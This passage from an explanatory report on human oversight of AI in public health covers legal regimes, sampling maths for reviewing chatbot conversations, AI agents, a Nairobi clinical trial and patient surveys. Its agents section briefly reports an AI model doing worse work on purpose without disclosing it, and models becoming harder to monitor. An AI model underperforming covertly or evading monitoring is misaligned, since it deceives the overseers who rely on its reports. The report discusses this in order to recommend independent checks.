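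For example, a council officer might approve an AI recommendation to end a disabled man's home care. The system relied on a record that he lived with his daughter, but his latest letter said that she had moved out. If the officer never opened the letter, the man could argue that no reasonable officer would have made the decision without reading it. He would not have to prove that the AI was generally inaccurate or that the decision was fully automated.

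However, the duty is easy to meet. Officials can normally decide how much to investigate, and a court intervenes only if they investigated unreasonably little. An officer with 200 cases a day could argue that a brief check was reasonable. The duty also applies only to those exercising public powers, and a person must usually go to court within three months to enforce it.

A 2020 case on facial recognition by police in South Wales gives the argument some support, although it rested on equality law. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept that having an officer check each match was enough, since people can also make mistakes. A public health body that relied on a reviewer instead of testing its system for bias could face a similar challenge.

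### Federal and state rules in the United States

Federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including allocating care in public insurance.

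Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

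HHS, the federal health department, adopted its own AI strategy in December 2025, which applies the OMB practices across its divisions, including CMS, which runs the WISeR pilot, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The memorandum does not cover a state or county health department that builds its own outreach list. It instructs agencies and does not by itself give the public a right to sue.

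Several states have stricter rules for insurers. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. AI may not refuse, delay or change care on that ground, and insurers there must periodically review their AI tools' performance and results. Texas bars automated systems from making, "wholly or partly", a decision to refuse care. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review refusals based on medical necessity, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

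Arizona's wording addresses nominal oversight most directly, because a doctor who signs a batch of refusals unread is not exercising independent judgement. But to check compliance, regulators would have to examine how long reviews took and which files doctors opened. These laws concern insurance, so they do not apply to a vaccination campaign. They do not govern traditional Medicare either.

### The World Health Organization's guidance

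The WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health says that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It calls for human supervision at points before and after a system enters use, and recommends ways for individuals and groups to question decisions and seek redress. Including groups is useful in public health because a faulty rule can harm a whole district.

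The guidance is not binding. A ministry can adopt it as policy or write it into contracts, but residents cannot enforce it unless national law lets them. It has the most influence where there is little other regulation of AI, and where a ministry may also have the fewest staff to supervise a system.

### Override, evidence and redress compared

| Rules | Who must be able to override? | Must anyone show that oversight works? | What can an affected person demand? |
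|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overseers appointed by the deployer | The provider must show that the design allows effective oversight, but nobody has to measure reviewers' performance | Notice and an explanation, for most Annex III uses |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation, if the person asks | No specific test | Human intervention and a chance to contest, in many cases |
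| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Someone at the organisation, if the person asks | The organisation may have to justify a claim of meaningful involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Tameside duty | The official who holds the power | Only reasonable inquiries in the case at hand | A court's review of the decision |
| OMB memorandum | Suitable staff at the federal agency | The agency must test and monitor the system and train its staff | Human review and an appeal, where appropriate |
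| State insurance laws | A doctor or other qualified clinician | California requires reviews of the tool, not of the clinician | An appeal under insurance law |
| WHO guidance | People in general | It recommends evaluation | Nothing enforceable |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring proof, because a provider must document that its system meets the human oversight requirements in Article 14. But providers normally assess their own compliance for health uses in Annex III, because only some biometric systems in that annex need an outside assessor. A provider could show that the override button works without testing whether a tired nurse would know when to press it. Dennstädt and colleagues report that breaching the duties for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

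Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This right applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems do not take effect until December 2027.

### What none of the rules reaches

Several common health promotion systems are outside all of these oversight rules, even in countries that have them:

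- a charity's call list, if the charity is not acting for a public authority and a missed call has no significant effect on any one person
- an app that adjusts the timing or wording of exercise prompts, if its maker presents it as a wellness product and not a medical device
- a chatbot that gives general advice, apart from the EU's duty to disclose that it is AI
- a system that divides medicines between clinics, because it makes decisions about clinics and not about individual patients
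- a tool that scans news and social media for signs of an outbreak

Other laws still apply to some of these systems. Data protection law limits the personal information they can collect, and equality law can forbid discrimination. But these laws do not generally give anyone the job of overriding an AI system.

The gap exists mainly because legal tests usually depend on how seriously a decision affects one person. Suppose a reminder raises the chance that someone gets vaccinated from 60% to 62%, and a faulty rule leaves 50,000 people off the reminder list. Each person's chance of vaccination is two percentage points lower, which is unlikely to count as a significant effect, even though about 1,000 fewer people in the group get vaccinated.

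The same legal gap could affect the plan for the deprived town. If the plan recommended healthier school meals and new walking routes, it would not be a decision about any named resident, so Article 22 would give residents no right to contest it. Data protection law could still stop the AI from using their legal and shopping records. If the professional worked for the local council, the Tameside duty might require the council to make reasonable inquiries before adopting the plan. That duty would probably not apply if the professional worked for the philanthropist's charity.

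## What can oversight do when no one can review each decision?

A right to human review helps only if someone has the time and knowledge to carry it out. In public health, there may be too many decisions for staff to check, too little time before they take effect, or nobody nearby who could tell a good decision from a bad one.

### Volume and speed

Suppose a national health chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a day, and a reviewer needs three minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 5,000 hours a day, which is 625 people working eight hours each. If each reviewer has two days off a week, the service would have to employ 875. With that many staff, it could answer many of the questions without a chatbot.

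Most services can therefore read only a sample. If a fault occurs in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one example is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the fault occurs | People affected each day | Chance that a sample of 400 contains it | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 98% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 33% | About 3,000 |
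| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 4% | About 30,000 |

Three reviewers could read 400 conversations in a day. At that rate, they would need 75 days to read 30,000, and by then the rarest fault in the table would have affected about 750 people. The formula also assumes reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they miss 40% of faulty conversations, their chance of finding the most common fault in a sample of 400 falls from 98% to 91%.

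Even a small service can receive questions faster than staff can review the replies. Suppose nurses can approve 20 replies an hour, but 25 questions arrive. After eight hours, 40 people are waiting and the last of them will wait two hours, which is too long for a parent whose baby has a high fever. Nurses could instead check replies after they are sent, but that would be too late to stop the first bad one.

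### Finding rare faults

Software can flag conversations for review, such as those that mention a dose or a severe symptom. Suppose ten of the day's 100,000 conversations contain dangerous advice, and the software flags 2,000, including eight of the ten. A random sample of 400 flagged conversations then has an 83% chance of containing at least one dangerous case, compared with 4% for a sample of the same size drawn from all conversations. Thirteen reviewers could read all 2,000 flagged conversations.

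Software flags only the problems that someone anticipated. A rule that flagged any advice about cutting calories would have been useful for the eating disorder chatbot Tessa, but nobody had a reason to write one while Tessa followed a script. Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of the conversations that the software did not flag.

Users can reveal unexpected faults by reporting them, as one did with Tessa. But they can report only what they recognise as wrong. Raynes and Maese estimate in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit to a health professional after using AI. Many may not have needed the visit, but any whom a chatbot wrongly reassured missed a chance to have the mistake corrected. Only 4% of people who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy, yet a user who doubts an answer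 may ignore it and tell nobody.

A programme can also monitor outcomes, for example by introducing a chatbot in ten districts chosen at random and comparing their vaccination rates with those of ten others. This can reveal harm that no transcript shows, such as parents delaying vaccination because they found accurate answers confusing. It works best for common outcomes that appear within weeks.

Releasing an AI system in stages limits how many people a fault can affect. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. The pilot has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state has also brought in outside evaluators for its new health care pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

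The worst possible harm should determine how long each stage lasts. Under the statistical "rule of three", if n cases pass without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 safe cases, serious harm could still occur as often as once in every 100. A programme that wants to rule out a rate above one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 safe cases before it reduces review.

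### Systems that act in steps

An AI agent is harder to oversee than a chatbot because it does more between human checks. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 sources and defines a medical agent as a system that pursues a health goal with some autonomy. Such an agent may use other software, remember earlier interactions and carry out several steps before it makes a recommendation or acts.

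These abilities create new ways to fail. An early error can spread through later steps. Access to other software can introduce security weaknesses, and a lasting memory can expose private information. When several agents work together, it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

Suppose a health department asks an AI agent to raise measles vaccination rates. The agent searches the records, chooses families, books appointments and sends invitations. If it confuses the day and month in dates of birth, it may invite 3,000 families at the wrong time, even if every later step is correct. A reviewer who read only the invitations would find nothing wrong. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

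The department could apply the approval tiers described earlier to parts of a task, placing checks between steps. The agent might search records freely but stop for approval before it sends anything. A person could then compare 50 names on the list with the original records, which takes far less time than reading 3,000 invitations and is more likely to expose the confusion over dates.

Li and colleagues propose a governance framework covering seven areas: monitoring risks throughout a system's life, human oversight with a route for escalation, clear responsibility and liability, data protection, audit trails, fairness checks, and ethics review that involves several groups. They say it needs testing. The evidence behind it is thin, since only 12 of the 58 sources dealt with agents in the strict sense. Human oversight came up as a concern in only four sources, compared with 41 that covered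 safety and reliability.

Li and colleagues also recommend trying high-risk agents first in better-resourced institutions, where ethics review and auditing are stronger. These institutions are more likely to catch a fault, but a successful pilot there would not show that the agent is safe in a rural clinic with no specialist to correct it. Starting there could also delay help for the places that need it most. Li and colleagues themselves warn against concentrating the benefits of agents in well-resourced institutions.

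Checking an agent's own account of its work may not be enough. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer AI models are harder to oversee than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. A department should therefore also check an agent's results against records the agent did not write, such as the clinic's appointment book.

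### Where there is no expert to ask

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Clinics in sub-Saharan Africa may adopt AI because they have no specialist, so requiring a specialist to check every result could leave patients with no service.

Some legal scholars would move the main responsibility for oversight from the clinic to the state. They base this proposal on the human right to science, under which everyone should be able to benefit from scientific progress. Governments would have to certify AI systems before use, regulate them and provide remedies for harm. A clinic without a doctor could then lawfully use a certified system.

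Certification can rely on a small, central group of experts, since ten specialists in a capital city can test a system that 1,000 clinics will use. But a certificate cannot show whether the system still works a year later, or whether one clinic's scanner produces images too poor for the system to read. Regulators may also lack the power to act. Kenya's medical device regulator, for example, decided that an AI tool for clinicians in Nairobi fell outside its remit.

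That tool reverses the usual roles by having the AI check the clinician. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested it in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The clinicians were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with the AI and 51 to work without it.

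As a clinical officer entered notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o analysed them and displayed green for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns. The officer could ignore the advice. An earlier version in the same clinics gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visit. Doctors who did not know which group a patient was in then decided whether the treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or received the wrong prescription.

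Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the AI and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show that the AI prevented treatment failures. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

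Other results were more encouraging. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the AI wrote fuller notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The AI cost about four US cents per patient.

A panel of family doctors also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 28%. Failing to follow good advice seems to have been a bigger problem in this trial than following bad advice, although the panel judged clinicians' decisions, not patient outcomes.

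An independent safety board oversaw the trial without needing anyone to approve each piece of advice. It reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious events, which included six deaths, to the AI. But Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare, so monitoring outcomes in a network of this size could not rule out a modest increase.

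Every patient in the trial saw a trained clinician, and the urban clinics already audited their care regularly, so the trial is weak evidence about villages with no clinician. Having the system check the person's work, rather than the reverse, could still be useful in outreach. A health worker could draw up her own list of home visits and then use a system to flag women she had missed. This would help with the omissions that a person reviewing a finished list is least likely to notice.

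### Should a system ever act alone?

Human review can make a system less accurate if the reviewers do not meet the break-even condition, and it can delay patients' care. Suppose a clinic has 600 chest X-rays, 30 of which show tuberculosis, and the only available radiologist can read 40 a week. She would find 28 of the cases, but reading all the X-rays would take her 15 weeks. Software would find 27 on the first day. Waiting for the radiologist would add one diagnosis, but patients with an infectious disease would wait more than seven weeks on average. If the clinic acted on the software's results at once, she could spend her time on the images that were hardest for the software.

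Utah is the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). The state's medical board wants the pilot halted.

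China has taken the opposite position since 2022, prohibiting automatically generated prescriptions for online consultations so that an identifiable physician remains responsible for each one. This makes it clear whom to hold accountable, but a doctor who signs hundreds of prescriptions unread adds little protection and may take the blame for the software's mistakes. An organisation can instead accept liability for everything its system decides. Accountability therefore requires a named person or body with the power to correct the system, but not a signature on every decision.

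Rare failures are a stronger objection to autonomy. A faulty update can harm more people than a careless doctor can, because it can affect everyone who uses the system on the same day. If an update spoiled 1% of the national chatbot's answers, 1,000 people a day would get a bad one. Human reviewers might miss the fault too, but a service that had let its staff go because the system rarely failed would have nobody to take over when it did.

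Oversight without review of each decision also raises the question of consent. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 primary care clinicians. More than half of the adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Only about a third of the clinicians expected patients to be comfortable. *蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the poll, adds that patients' trust in AI to choose drugs and read scans fell sharply if no clinician was involved.

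Other surveys suggest more reluctance. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if a provider relied on AI to diagnose and treat them. The wording may explain part of the difference from Gallup's result, because "relied on" suggests that the clinician defers to the machine. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 53% said they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

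People's use of AI can differ from their stated views of it. A survey commissioned by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that the share of adults open to AI in health care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Yet 51% had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. People may object less to a tool they choose themselves than to one their doctor or health department chooses.

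These surveys are about medical care in the United States, so they are weak evidence of what people elsewhere think of a call list or a vaccination chatbot. They do suggest that many patients would consent to the use of AI only if a person could override it. Those patients probably imagine a clinician with time to read their record. A service that promises an override but gives its clinicians only a few seconds per case does not meet that condition. It would be more honest to tell people that the system acts alone and offer them another way to get care.

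### What a justification should contain

Smith and colleagues' third recommendation is to record a justification when a system has autonomy. To be useful, the justification should be specific enough that someone could later show it was wrong. Calling the system "accurate and efficient" would be too vague. The table gives an invented example for a city's vaccination chatbot.

| What to record | Example |
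|---|---|
| The decisions the system may make alone | It answers general questions about vaccines and passes questions about symptoms or a person's own medicines to a nurse |
| Why nobody reviews each decision | Reading 5,000 conversations a day would take more than 31 full-time staff, and parents would have to wait for answers |
| How it compares with the alternatives | On 1,000 past questions, the chatbot was right 96% of the time, nurses 94%, and nurses who checked the chatbot 95% |
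| The worst credible harm, and how common it could be | False reassurance about an allergy did not occur in 3,000 test conversations, so the rate could be up to 1 in 1,000 |
| How staff will find faults | They read every flagged conversation and 200 others a day, follow up users' reports, and compare vaccination rates by district |
| Who is responsible, and who can stop it | The immunisation manager is responsible, and the duty nurse can switch users to a phone line |
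| What users will know | The first message explains that they are talking to an AI and how to reach a nurse |
| When permission ends | After six months, after any change to the model, or at the first serious harm |

Several of these entries reflect requirements in Li and colleagues' framework, such as credible evidence of benefit, disclosure of how autonomous a system is, and access to human review. The framework also calls for separate tests on different patient groups, so the city should break down the 96% figure by language and age.

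Writing down the figures can change the decision. With 5,000 conversations a day, even a rate of one in 1,000 could mean five parents a day receiving false reassurance about an allergy. The city might then decide to send all allergy questions to nurses and let the chatbot answer the rest.

The AI in the HL-PIVOT scenario would have a much weaker case for acting alone. It has produced only one plan, a professional who knows the town is available to review it, and a delay of a few weeks would do little harm.
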